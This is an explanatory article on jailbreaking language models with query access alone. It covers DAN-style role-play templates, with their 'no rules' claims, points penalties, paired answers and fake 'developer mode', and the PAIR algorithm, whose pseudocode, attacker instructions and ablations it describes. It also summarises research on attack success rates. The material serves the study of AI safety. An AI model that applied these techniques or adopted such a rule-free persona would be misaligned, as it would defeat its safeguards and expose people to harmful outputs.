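# PAIR and DAN: jailbreaking language models with query access alone

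## What is a jailbreak, and what does an attacker with only query access have to work with?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the string and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models with further training in how to behave towards users, which includes refusing requests for things like malware or help with fraud. Users have looked for ways around these refusals since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

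DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a family of prompts that users wrote by hand and shared online starting in the winter of 2022–23. Each prompt tells the chatbot to play a character that doesn't have to follow the chatbot's rules. PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, is an algorithm from October 2023 in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until a second model answers it. Both methods require only the ability to send prompts and read the replies, which any ordinary customer has.

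*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early working definition of a jailbreak. The attacker starts with a prompt P that asks for something off limits and submits a modified prompt P′, hoping for an on-topic response to P. In the paper's running example, P asks what tools one needs to cut down a stop sign. The attack is judged against the model's response to P alone. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study of jailbreak prompts shared online, gives an example of a question that the model refuses when asked it alone but answers in detail when the jailbreak prompt is added. One of the six models tested in that study, an early open model called Dolly, showed almost no resistance even without a jailbreak prompt, so it makes little sense to speak of jailbreaking it.

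### How a model learns to refuse

After its first stage of training, on a vast body of text, a model has no settled habit of refusing anything. Developers add that habit afterwards, typically through supervised fine-tuning followed by learning from preferences, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example conversations, including harmful requests followed by polite refusals, and adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities) to make such replies more likely. Learning from preferences uses comparisons in which people or another model mark which of several replies is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns those comparisons into a score and trains the model to produce replies that score well. Direct preference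 optimisation adjusts the weights using pairs of better and worse replies, without a score.

This training produces a boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, and two requests for the same information can fall on opposite sides of it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, says the company had traditionally trained ChatGPT either to comply in full or to refuse outright, depending on the intent that the prompt suggested. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, two prompts that asked for the same figures on setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that opened by asking how to light the charge.

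For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ scores a reply's helpfulness and $s$ its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A plainly unsafe reply therefore gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. Training now depends less on guessing the user's intent and more on checking what the model writes. It can still only make unsafe replies less likely, because it works by reward.

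A trained model has no rule that guarantees refusal, only weights that make refusal the probable continuation of certain prompts. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests, with no jailbreak attached, to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request twenty times, with different random seeds and temperatures (the temperature sets how readily the model picks a less likely token). Responses were labelled as refusals, partial answers or full answers, and depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests did not get the same label every time. Some of this variation is noise in the labelling. In the one model that Larsen examined closely, the least consistent results were mostly for requests for copyrighted text, where it is unclear what the model ought to do. The models are also small. Even so, the results suggest that repeating a harmful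 request is sometimes enough to get past a refusal.

Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained versions of two models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the versions from before safety training. The probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens of a reply than over the later ones. They then forced the Llama without safety training to begin its replies with an apology and "but I cannot", and the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Much of refusal in these models therefore depended on how the reply began. The models are old by now. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a new defence, still treats this dependence on the first few tokens as a known property of current models, but it cites the 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues for the point.

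A developer also cannot prove that the habit will hold. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that some ciphers have a formal proof of security under stated conditions, but the learning algorithms in common use do not. Developers adopt defences because they seem to work.

### The problem an attacker has to solve

The paper that introduced PAIR, by Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, states the attacker's task as a search:

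$$\text{find } P \ \text{ such that } \ \mathrm{JUDGE}(P, R) = 1, \quad \text{where } R \sim q_T(P).$$

Here $T$ is the target, the model under attack. The distribution $q_T(P)$ gives the probability of each whole reply to the prompt $P$, computed by multiplying the next-token probabilities along the reply, and $R \sim q_T(P)$ means that the reply $R$ is one draw from it. JUDGE takes the prompt and the reply and returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else. An objective, the particular content the attacker wants, guides both the writing of prompts and the judging of replies.

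In the formula, $P$ can be any text of any length, even one that doesn't resemble the original request, provided that the reply delivers the content. Since $R$ is sampled at random, the same $P$ may work once and fail the next time. Experimenters mostly suppress this randomness by setting the target's temperature to zero, as Chao and colleagues did, so that the model always takes its most probable token. This makes experiments easier to repeat, but it also hides the variation that Larsen measured.

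The judge can be a person, a classifier or another language model. The crudest judge in use is a list of stock phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or similar string, so even a nonsense reply can count as a jailbreak. Wei and colleagues used a separate label, "unclear", for replies that miss the point, such as directions for making a bath bomb in answer to a question about bombs. No judge is fully reliable, and the choice of judge affects the results.

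Those results normally take the form of an attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for one harmful behaviour $y$, one attack method $g$ and one target $f$. The method produces $N$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the target replies to each, and a classifier $c$ returns 1 or 0:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big).$$

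This is a share of attempts, whereas for PAIR, Chao and colleagues report the share of requests for which the search found a working prompt before its budget ran out. The two measures can differ widely. If an attacker tries ten prompts for each of ten requests and exactly one prompt works for each request, the success rate is 10% of attempts but 100% of requests.

Either way, someone has to choose a list of requests first, and three lists recur in the literature. AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, contains 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly. JBB-Behaviors, which Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) published with *JailbreakBench*, has 100 behaviours in ten categories, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic to catch models that refuse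 on keywords alone. HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 behaviours, 400 of them text alone and 110 involving an image. The lists overlap, since JBB-Behaviors took 18% of its entries from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. They also differ in the kinds of request they include. For example, 100 of HarmBench's behaviours are requests for copyrighted text, the category on which Larsen's model wavered most.

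### What the attacker can see

An attacker with black-box access, or query access, can send prompts and read replies but cannot see how the system produces them. Definitions differ slightly. NIST counts any confidence scores that a service returns as part of query access, whereas the leaderboard in *JailbreakBench* by Chao and colleagues treats access to token probabilities as a separate level. DAN and PAIR do not use these probabilities. Wei and colleagues also barred their attacker from editing the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or the earlier messages, which is roughly the position of someone typing into a public chat page.

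An attacker with white-box access also has the model's weights, which anyone can download if the developer publishes them. The weights let the attacker compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. The best-known white-box attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from Zou and colleagues. It appends a string of tokens to the request and adjusts them to make the target more likely to open its reply with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is". In each round, GCG uses gradients to find token swaps that should raise this probability, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. It typically runs for 500 rounds, and the finished string often looks like gibberish.

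A GCG attacker can watch the loss fall while the target is still refusing, but those rounds would all look alike to an attacker with only query access. The black-box attacker also can't see the model's internal state before it replies. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a simple linear readout of that state at the last token of the prompt predicted almost perfectly whether each of seven models would refuse. Using such a readout requires the weights, so a black-box attacker has to send the prompt and wait for the reply.

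Even a refusal can help an attacker, because it may give a reason, reveal how the model construed the request, or offer a tamer version of the answer. A person can use that to revise the prompt, and so can a language model. In PAIR, the failed prompt, the reply and the judge's score all go back to the model that writes the next attempt. Yuan and colleagues now train OpenAI's models to give a brief rationale and constructive alternatives when they decline, which is better for honest users but presumably also tells an attacker more.

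An attacker can learn more by comparing replies. If one wording gets a refusal and a near-identical wording gets an answer, as with o3 and the pyrotechnics, the attacker has learned something about where the boundary between them lies, without seeing the model's weights. A single refusal is weak evidence if the target runs with some randomness, because the same prompt may work on another try. In PAIR's set-up, the target answers each prompt with no memory of the previous ones, so a failed attempt uses one query and doesn't affect the next.

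The attacker often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. Many companies put filters on the model's inputs and outputs, which Mazeika and colleagues call system-level defences, and a filter's message can look much like a refusal by the model.

### Universal or transferable, static or adaptive

A universal prompt works for many requests to the same model, while a transferable prompt works on a model other than the one on which the attacker found it. Zou and colleagues sought both properties by optimising a single suffix over 25 harmful behaviours, to make it universal, and over several open models together, to make it transfer to commercial chatbots whose weights they could not see. Either property can occur alone. A prompt might get one model to answer nearly any request but fail on other models, or it might extract one specific answer from five different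 models but fail on other questions.

Transfer is a poor test of safety, though it appeals to experimenters because they only have to resend old prompts. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao and colleagues point out that prompts found on an undefended model give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve against a defended one, since a new prompt may succeed where an old one fails.

A static attack sends prompts fixed in advance. In an adaptive attack, as Wei and colleagues use the word, the attacker chooses the next prompt based on the model's responses to earlier variations. (Security researchers also call an attack adaptive when its designer tailored it to a particular defence, and *JailbreakBench* uses the word in that sense.) Whether an attack is static depends on how a prompt is used rather than on its text. GCG, for example, produces its suffix through hundreds of rounds of feedback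 from an open model, but sending the finished suffix to a commercial chatbot is a static attack.

DAN is a fixed template written by people, with a slot where the user pastes in whatever they want answered. Chao and colleagues call such templates universal because one template accepts any behaviour, regardless of how many requests it actually gets answered. People adapted jailbreak prompts between them over months, and Shen and colleagues found 28 user accounts that kept refining theirs over more than 100 days. PAIR adapts its prompt within a single run, without a human in the loop. It takes one request at a time and returns a prompt written for that request alone.

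## How does a DAN-style role-play template work?

The first DAN template appeared on Reddit in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) traces it to a 22-year-old college student who posted as walkerspider and gave only his first name, Walker. He had been reading a forum where users shared ways to make the chatbot imitate a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl". Others there were building evil versions of ChatGPT. Walker told Getahun (2023), for *Breaking ChatGPT*, that he wanted a neutral character that didn't follow ChatGPT's restrictions, and that the prompt took about an hour and a half of testing.

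Sources disagree about who created DAN. Know Your Meme's wiki entry, *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, credits a Reddit user other than Walker with the first guide to DAN, on 15 December. But the template in that entry opens with the same words that the Post attributes to Walker, so one user probably copied the other, and two news outlets interviewed Walker as the author. The earliest DAN prompt that Shen and colleagues found dates from 8 January 2023, in a smaller forum for sharing prompts. The December post appeared on r/ChatGPT, but the prompts they gathered from that forum begin only in February 2023, which probably explains the later date.

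Within days of Walker's post, some users found that ChatGPT refused certain questions even while playing DAN. They suspected that OpenAI was closing the loophole (the company declined to comment), and they reworded the prompt until it worked again, which produced the numbered versions. Know Your Meme dates DAN 2.0 to 16 December and DAN 3.0 to 9 January. The maker of a version 2.5 noticed that certain words in the prompt, such as "inappropriate", made ChatGPT drop the character. DAN 5.0, which added a points system, came out on 4 February and went viral. According to Vice, DAN 6.0 and a shortened version called SAM, for "Simple DAN", followed on 7 February. Kotaku reports that the revisions changed the number of points, the size of the penalty and which OpenAI rules DAN was supposed to break.

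By then people no longer had to follow the forums to get a working prompt. Jailbreak Chat, a website that Fortune (2023) covered that April, collected prompts from Reddit and elsewhere and let visitors vote on how well each one worked. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) recovered 76 distinct prompts from 188 archived copies of the site. *Objective Matters* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning affects safety, still uses a text very close to the first version of the DAN template as one of its test attacks.

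### The parts of a template

*GUARD* (2025), which generates role-play tests for language models, sorts the recurring content of these templates into eight characteristics, including naming the character, denying that it has limits, specifying the format of the answer and reminding the model what the character can do. Templates vary in how much they use each characteristic, but most of the DAN family shares a few components.

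The template opens by introducing a character, usually another AI, that has escaped the usual limits, so that refusing would be out of character. Early versions supported this claim with trivial examples, such as DAN telling the user the time or pretending to browse the internet. ChatGPT couldn't check the time or browse the internet in 2022, so these examples encouraged it to make things up. Several later templates explicitly require the character to make up an answer if it doesn't know one, so an answer given in character may be fiction.

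The template then states, usually more than once, that no rules apply. When Shen and colleagues compared the prompts closest to the original DAN, the phrases that recurred most often were statements that DAN needn't follow the rules. A related instruction bans the wording of a refusal, so the character may not say it is unable to do something. Some templates also ban apologies and warnings.

The points system is the best-known part. DAN 5.0 gave the character 35 points (its author called them tokens, but they are unrelated to the tokens a model reads) and took away four for each refusal. DAN would cease to exist when the points ran out, so the ninth refusal would end the character. A template that Shen and colleagues chose as typical of its group is harsher. It starts with ten points and deducts five for each refusal, though it also awards five for each answer in character.

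This score exists only as text in the conversation. No program tracks it, and a user cannot switch ChatGPT off. SessionGloomy, the Reddit user who wrote DAN 5.0, described the effect as scaring the model. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist interviewed by The Washington Post, explained it instead as the model producing a likely continuation of a conversation that contained a death threat. The only evidence that the points helped comes from posts by SessionGloomy and other users, and it includes no comparison with the same template without the points.

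An order to stay in character is meant to make the persona last beyond the first reply. It also gives the user a short reminder to send whenever the model slips back into its normal voice, instead of pasting in the whole template again. In one of Walker's early screenshots, ChatGPT ended its answer with this reminder.

Finally, many templates, including the first version of DAN, ask for two answers to every question, one labelled as the ordinary chatbot and one as the character. The model can give its trained refusal under the first label, but the template still asks for a second answer and defines it by how it differs from the first. The user's question goes at the end of the template.

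The most careful test of which parts matter is in *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), though it uses a different template called AIM, in which a character named Niccolo Machiavelli asks an amoral AI questions. The researchers changed one part at a time and then asked for misinformation, counting any reply short of an outright refusal as a success. Renaming the AI made little difference, consistent with their observation that many DAN variants differ only in the character's name and perform about equally well. Removing every statement that the AI was amoral cut the success rate by almost half, and so did removing every instruction never to refuse. Shortening those statements instead of removing them reduced the success rate less. The instruction to answer in detail mainly affected how detailed the replies were.

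The test used one template and one kind of request, and it didn't cover points or paired answers. Still, it suggests that the character's lack of scruples and the ban on refusing matter far more than who the character is.

### What people were sharing in 2023

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. They classed 1,405 of these, about 9%, as jailbreak prompts. They relied mostly on labels from the people sharing the prompts, such as the tag "Jailbreak", and counted every prompt on a dedicated jailbreak site as a jailbreak prompt. To check the labels, three people independently labelled a random sample of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 ordinary ones, and agreed almost perfectly. The collection only records what people posted, so it doesn't show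 how often anyone used a given prompt.

To find groups of similar prompts among the 1,405, the researchers measured every pair's Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They converted the distances into similarity scores and linked two prompts if their score exceeded 0.5. This linked about 4,500 of nearly a million pairs, or 0.457%. They then used the Louvain algorithm to divide the network into groups. The algorithm seeks the division with the highest modularity, a measure of how much denser the links inside groups are than they would be in a randomly wired network.

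The result was 131 groups, which the paper calls communities. More than 90% of them had fewer than nine prompts, and a typical small group came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The researchers examined the 11 largest groups and named each after its main device. Four of these show how the original idea developed:

| Group | What the template does | Mean length (tokens) | Seen in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
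| Basic | Turns the chatbot into DAN and repeats that DAN has no rules | 426 | January to October |
| Advanced | Cancels earlier instructions, claims a special "developer mode" and requires an answer | 934 | February to November |
| Opposite | Sets up two voices, the second of which contradicts the first | 454 | January to August |
| Virtualization | Builds a fictional world and places the other devices inside it | 850 | February to May |

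The Advanced prompts draw more on computer security than on acting. They present the unrestricted mode as a real feature that OpenAI once offered, and say the model hasn't heard of it because its training data stops in 2021. This gives the model a reason to accept a claim it can't check. The Advanced prompts are also more than twice as long as the Basic ones.

A template can affect the tone of a model's answer as well as whether the model answers. In the Opposite group, the second voice often belittles the first, and an automatic scorer rated more than 13% of the replies to these prompts as toxic, compared with 0.01% for the Basic group.

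Levenshtein distance measures differences in spelling, so these groups collect templates with similar wording, and two templates that use the same trick in different words can end up in different groups. The name DAN is among the top ten keywords in four of the 11 largest groups, including Virtualization, and a "BetterDAN" appears in Opposite. The Basic group stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI had blocked it, but the DAN character had already spread well beyond that group.

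Jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, about 1.5 times the length of ordinary prompts, and they grew longer over the year. Their length peaked in June, September and November, the months when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT. Writers may have been adding material to get past new safeguards, though three coinciding months don't establish that. Yu and colleagues found a lower average of 355 tokens in their collection of 448 prompts, but the lengths varied very widely.

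It is unclear how much the extra length helps. Yu and colleagues report a significant correlation of about 0.2 between a prompt's length and its success. Shen and colleagues found a similar correlation of 0.16 across 55 prompts, which may have fallen short of significance only because the sample was smaller. Both correlations are weak, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only around 4% of the variation in success.

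Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak prompt, 632 (79%) shared only one, and Shen and colleagues conclude that the prompts came mainly from amateurs. An account isn't necessarily a person, though, and someone who posts a prompt may not have written it. The most prolific account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those came out.

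Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. The group of prompts that the researchers named "Anarchy" took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The Discord users who wrote them had asked others not to post them publicly, to avoid detection. But from September 2023, websites such as FlowGPT supplied more than three-quarters of new jailbreak prompts.

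### Why these prompts are hard to tell from games

Shen and colleagues examined whether such prompts can be detected by their meaning, whatever their wording. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of 384 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then reduced each list to two numbers and plotted all the prompts on a map.

The mapping software placed most of the jailbreak prompts near a cluster of ordinary prompts, which it summarised as "game-player-user-story". The researchers read these ordinary prompts and found people asking ChatGPT to play a virtual character for entertainment. A filter that blocked every prompt in that region would therefore block many harmless users.

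This overlap is unsurprising because almost all of a template's text sets up a game, and the harmful part is whatever the user puts in the slot. In the test set of Yu and colleagues, harmful requests averaged between 8 and 17 tokens depending on the category, against 355 for the prompts around them, so the request would make up about 2 to 5% of the whole message. A template with an empty slot may contain nothing harmful apart from the claim to have no rules, which characters in plenty of legitimate fiction also make.

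The map is only suggestive, however. A two-dimensional map can't preserve all the distances in a 384-dimensional space, and the researchers judged closeness from the picture rather than training a detector and counting its mistakes. A classifier trained on jailbreak prompts could detect features that a general measure of meaning misses, such as the ban on refusing.

### How people write their own

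Online collections tend to contain prompts that somebody thought worth sharing, and they leave out failed drafts. To observe how people write jailbreak prompts, Yu and colleagues recruited 92 people who had all used ChatGPT before. Half, labelled novices, rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or below out of 10, and the other half, labelled experts, rated theirs at 6 or above. In each group, 23 people could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts and 23 had to work alone.

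Every participant tried to get GPT-3.5 to answer the same request for a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples. Participants could try as often as they liked, starting a new conversation for each attempt. Annotators then scored the replies from 0, for a refusal, to 3, for a detailed answer.

The experts did better and more often succeeded in several different ways, while some novices never got past a refusal. Thirty-nine of the 46 novices and 11 of the experts began by asking for the story directly, and these requests all failed. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions. Those attempts failed too, so ordering the model to ignore its rules, without a story around the order, was evidently not enough.

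Most of the experts imitated prompts already in circulation and even reused names like DAN and AntiGPT. The novices had fewer examples to copy, yet many of them came up with role play and disguised intentions on their own, and their prompts were more varied. Some used a framing that wasn't in the researchers' collection, in which the fake story would supposedly protect somebody from harm. Every participant who tried this got at least one detailed answer.

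Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to people's best scores (p = 0.12). Yu and colleagues take this to mean that people do well enough without help, but with 46 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

The task was also fairly easy. GPT-3.5 was not the strongest model available, and when the researchers tested existing prompts, misinformation was one of the two kinds of request that most easily got detailed answers. The study therefore shows that ordinary users in 2023 could write a working jailbreak for a request near the edge of what the model would refuse. It is much weaker evidence about more dangerous requests or later models.

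Nine of the participants who used ChatGPT began by requesting a finished jailbreak prompt, and ChatGPT refused. Asking for part of one worked better, for example an excuse a wrongdoer might give, or a rewrite that made a draft sound harmless or more complicated. One participant presented the exercise to ChatGPT as a word game, had it write a prompt, passed the prompt to the target, and brought back the target's reply so that ChatGPT could revise the prompt.

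Yu and colleagues then built a program to automate this process. One model rewrote a prompt, a second rated how harmful the target's reply was, and the cycle repeated for up to 100 rounds. Of 766 prompts that had failed in the human study, the program turned 729 into prompts that produced the fake story.

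## How does PAIR find a jailbreak?

PAIR automates the kind of trial and error that Yu and colleagues observed in their participants. Yu and colleagues also built a program, but it needed failed human prompts to start from, whereas PAIR needs only a description of the content the attacker wants. Chao and colleagues' figures below come from the July 2024 revision of their paper.

### One stream, step by step

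A stream is one conversation with the attacker model, the language model that writes the prompts. The attacker model receives the objective and writes a first prompt. The program sends that prompt to the target, and the judge scores the prompt and the reply together. If the prompt produced a jailbreak, the search ends. Otherwise, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the conversation, and the attacker model writes another prompt.

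```
for each of N streams, in parallel:
    history = empty
    repeat up to K times:
        assessment, P = attacker(objective, approach, history)
        R = target(P)            # the target receives P and nothing else
        S = judge(P, R)          # 1 = jailbreak, 0 = not a jailbreak
        if S = 1: stop and return P
        add P, R and S to history
return "no jailbreak found"
```

Suppose the objective is cutting down a stop sign, as in the earlier example. The attacker model might first put the question inside a short story. If the target declines because damaging road signs is dangerous, the attacker model receives that reason and might then try a setting where removing a sign is somebody's job. If the target now explains how to report a damaged sign, the judge should still return 0, because the reply doesn't meet the objective.

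The target has no memory of earlier prompts, so a successful prompt works without the failed attempts that led to it. A company trying to detect the search would also have to compare separate conversations.

The judge in most of these experiments is Llama Guard, an open classifier that labels replies as safe or unsafe. Chao and colleagues chose it mainly because it rarely mistakes a harmless reply for a jailbreak. The attacker model's instructions describe a score from 1 to 10, which would show whether an attempt came closer than the previous one. Llama Guard gives only two values, so after a failure the attacker model can get more detail only from the wording of the target's reply.

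### What the attacker model is told to do

Chao and colleagues wrote three versions of the attacker model's instructions, each using an approach from persuasion research. The role-play version directs the attacker model to use fictional scenes and characters. The logical-appeal version directs it to use arguments that make answering seem reasonable, and the authority version directs it to cite sources or institutions that make the request seem credible. Different streams in the same run use different versions.

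In every version, the rest of the instructions state the objective, explain how the exchange works and provide example prompts, with a note on why each might succeed. They also give an agreeable opening line with which the target's reply should ideally begin. GCG is designed to make a similar phrase more likely, but PAIR can only check whether the line appears.

Before each new prompt, the attacker model has to write a few sentences interpreting the last reply and saying what to change. This is chain-of-thought prompting, which often improves a model's answer by having it write out intermediate reasoning first. The attacker model then generates the new prompt as a continuation of this assessment, which a person can also read afterwards.

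The attacker must output its assessment and its prompt as two labelled fields so that the program can tell them apart. When the attacker is an open model, Chao and colleagues write the beginning of its output themselves, let the model continue, and stop it at the closing bracket. They couldn't do this with GPT-3.5, which tended to make up an assessment on its first turn, when there was no earlier prompt to assess.

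The attacker model runs at a temperature of 1 and the target at 0, so almost all the variety in a run comes from the attacker model. Two streams with identical instructions will usually open with different prompts, but if they produced the same prompt, the target would normally give the same reply.

### Thirty streams of three

The number of streams, N, is the breadth of the search, and the number of prompts allowed in each stream, K, is its depth. A run can use at most N × K queries to the target. Thirty streams of depth 3 and three streams of depth 30 both allow up to 90 queries, but the first run tries up to 30 opening ideas, while the second tries three and can rewrite each one many more times. Chao and colleagues found that wide, shallow searches worked well and made 30 streams of depth 3 their default.

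A simple calculation shows what 90 queries can do. If every query has the same chance $p$ of success and the queries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{90}.$$

At $p = 5\%$, this comes to 99%, so a target that refuses 19 prompts out of 20 would almost certainly produce a jailbreak during the run. At $p = 0.1\%$, it is about 9%, and an attacker would need 693 queries for an even chance of success. A fixed query budget can therefore make a moderate difference between two models look like the difference between total failure and near-total safety.

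The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but PAIR deliberately bases each rewrite on the previous reply. The third prompt in a stream has a better chance of succeeding than the first if the feedback is useful, but it may have almost no chance if the attacker model keeps reusing a bad idea.

Repeated attempts can also be less varied than they look. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which one method used a single fixed prompt for each request, and the target ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The hundred "attempts" differed only because of small irregularities in how the server batched them. An easy check, which the paper recommends, is to count the distinct replies. PAIR's attacker model does vary its wording, but several streams could still use the same story with different names.

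A larger problem for the formula is that some requests are much harder than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own unknown chance of success instead of a shared one. Suppose half the requests have a 10% chance per query and the other half have none. The average is 5%, as in the example above, but 90 queries would succeed on about 50% of the requests rather than 99%. Whenever the chances differ between requests, independent attempts succeed on fewer requests than the formula predicts from the average.

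This also changes how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. If every attempt at a request has the same chance of success, the probability that all of them fail shrinks exponentially. The average failure rate over many requests falls more slowly because the hard requests remain. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses earlier results in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. Those results are not from PAIR but from Best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends many randomly altered versions of a request. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law even for Best-of-N. Extrapolating the success rate from 90 queries to 9,000 is therefore risky, whichever curve one uses.

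### Which parts of PAIR matter

Chao and colleagues ran ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system at a time. They targeted Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, and used the 100 requests in JBB-Behaviors. The success rates below are shares of these requests.

| What they varied | Set-up | Success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | Mixtral | 88% | 10.0 |
| Attacker model | Vicuna | 78% | 20.0 |
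| Attacker model | GPT-3.5 | 69% | 28.6 |
| Instructions | Complete | 93% | 13.0 |
| Instructions | Without example prompts | 76% | 14.0 |
| Instructions | Without self-assessment | 87% | 14.7 |

GPT-3.5 did worst as an attacker, although it was supposedly the largest of the three models. Chao and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5 had more safety training, which makes a model less useful for writing jailbreaks, and because they had less control over the format of its output. Neither reason concerns how well a model can reason about the target, and measuring the effect of attacker capability would require testing on more than a single easy target.

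The row for Mixtral and the row for complete instructions seem to describe the same set-up, yet one gives 88% and the other 93%. Because the attacker samples randomly and there are only 100 requests, chance could easily produce a five-point gap. Chance could also explain the six points lost by removing the self-assessment, so the evidence that the self-assessment helps is weak, at least on Vicuna. Chance is much less likely to explain the 17 points lost without the example prompts.

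PAIR works without a human in the loop only in the sense that nobody intervenes during a run. People supplied the examples and explained why they might work. Chao and colleagues report that without the examples, the attacker model's prompts tended to be more direct and less creative.

Role-play, the device behind DAN, was the most effective of the three approaches and accounted for 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks on Vicuna. Appeals to authority usually did worst. This ranking doesn't hold for every choice of attacker and target. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) reran PAIR with a different attacker model, Llama-3.1-8B, against Mistral-7B and the very small Qwen3-0.6B. Appeals to authority worked best on both targets, and role-play worked worst once each stream had three attempts.

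### How much is refinement, and how much is repeated sampling?

PAIR is named for iterative refinement, but a default run starts with up to 30 unrefined attempts, one in each of its 30 streams. When Chao and colleagues let streams run to a depth of 12 queries, the first or second query was the most likely to succeed, and going deeper brought diminishing returns. Beyond a depth of 50, performance fell because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself.

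Feedback may still be useful despite the early successes. Easy requests succeed at once and leave the search, so harder requests remain for the later rounds. A fairer test would compare a rewrite based on feedback with a fresh attempt at the same request.

Data from Maple and colleagues allow a rough version of that comparison. They used a single stream and 100 HarmBench requests, and varied the depth from 1 to 3. The last column below, calculated from their depth-1 results, gives the success rate that three independent attempts would reach if every request were equally hard.

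| Target and approach | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Three independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, role-play | 19% | 42% | 53% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B, logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B, authority | 24% | 47% | 69% | 56% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, role-play | 28% | 53% | 61% | 63% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, logical appeal | 31% | 56% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, authority | 35% | 61% | 75% | 73% |

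Because requests differ in difficulty, independent attempts could be expected to achieve at most the percentage in the last column. All three approaches beat it by 6 to 13 points on Mistral-7B, so the later prompts there were probably better than the first ones. On Qwen3-0.6B, the differences are small and go in both directions. Each percentage is based on only 100 requests, so the individual gaps are uncertain.

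An attacker with three queries can also try each approach once, without rewriting any prompts. On Mistral-7B, at least one of the three opening prompts worked for 48% of requests, which is lower than any single approach achieved with three rounds. On Qwen3-0.6B, at least one worked for 66%, which is better than three rounds of role-play or logical appeal but worse than three rounds of authority. Using all three approaches for three rounds each raised the success rate to 88% on Mistral-7B and 93% on Qwen3-0.6B. Rewriting prompts and varying the approach both helped, and neither was clearly better with only three queries.

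Repetition did better in a different test. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse of Google's Gemini models, used an attacker model that had ten turns and received its own history. The researchers ran 100 requests with 20 random seeds each. For each request, they used the share of first turns that succeeded to calculate what ten independent first turns would achieve. The calculated result was better than that of the full ten-turn procedure. Calculating it separately for each request avoids the problem of mixing easy and hard ones. However, the attacker wasn't PAIR, and a better-designed attacker might have made more use of the feedback.

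The wording of the prompts matters, whether or not the feedback helps. *All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) compared PAIR with sending the plain question repeatedly, allowing about 25 attempts for each. Against GPT-3.5, PAIR succeeded on 72.8% of questions, compared with 34.4% for the plain question. Against GPT-4, the figures were 84.6% and 46.9%. The success rates for the plain question are high partly because the list included questions that the models answered readily, such as requests for help with political lobbying. On malware, where GPT-3.5 almost always refused the plain question, PAIR raised the success rate from 3.3% to 70%.

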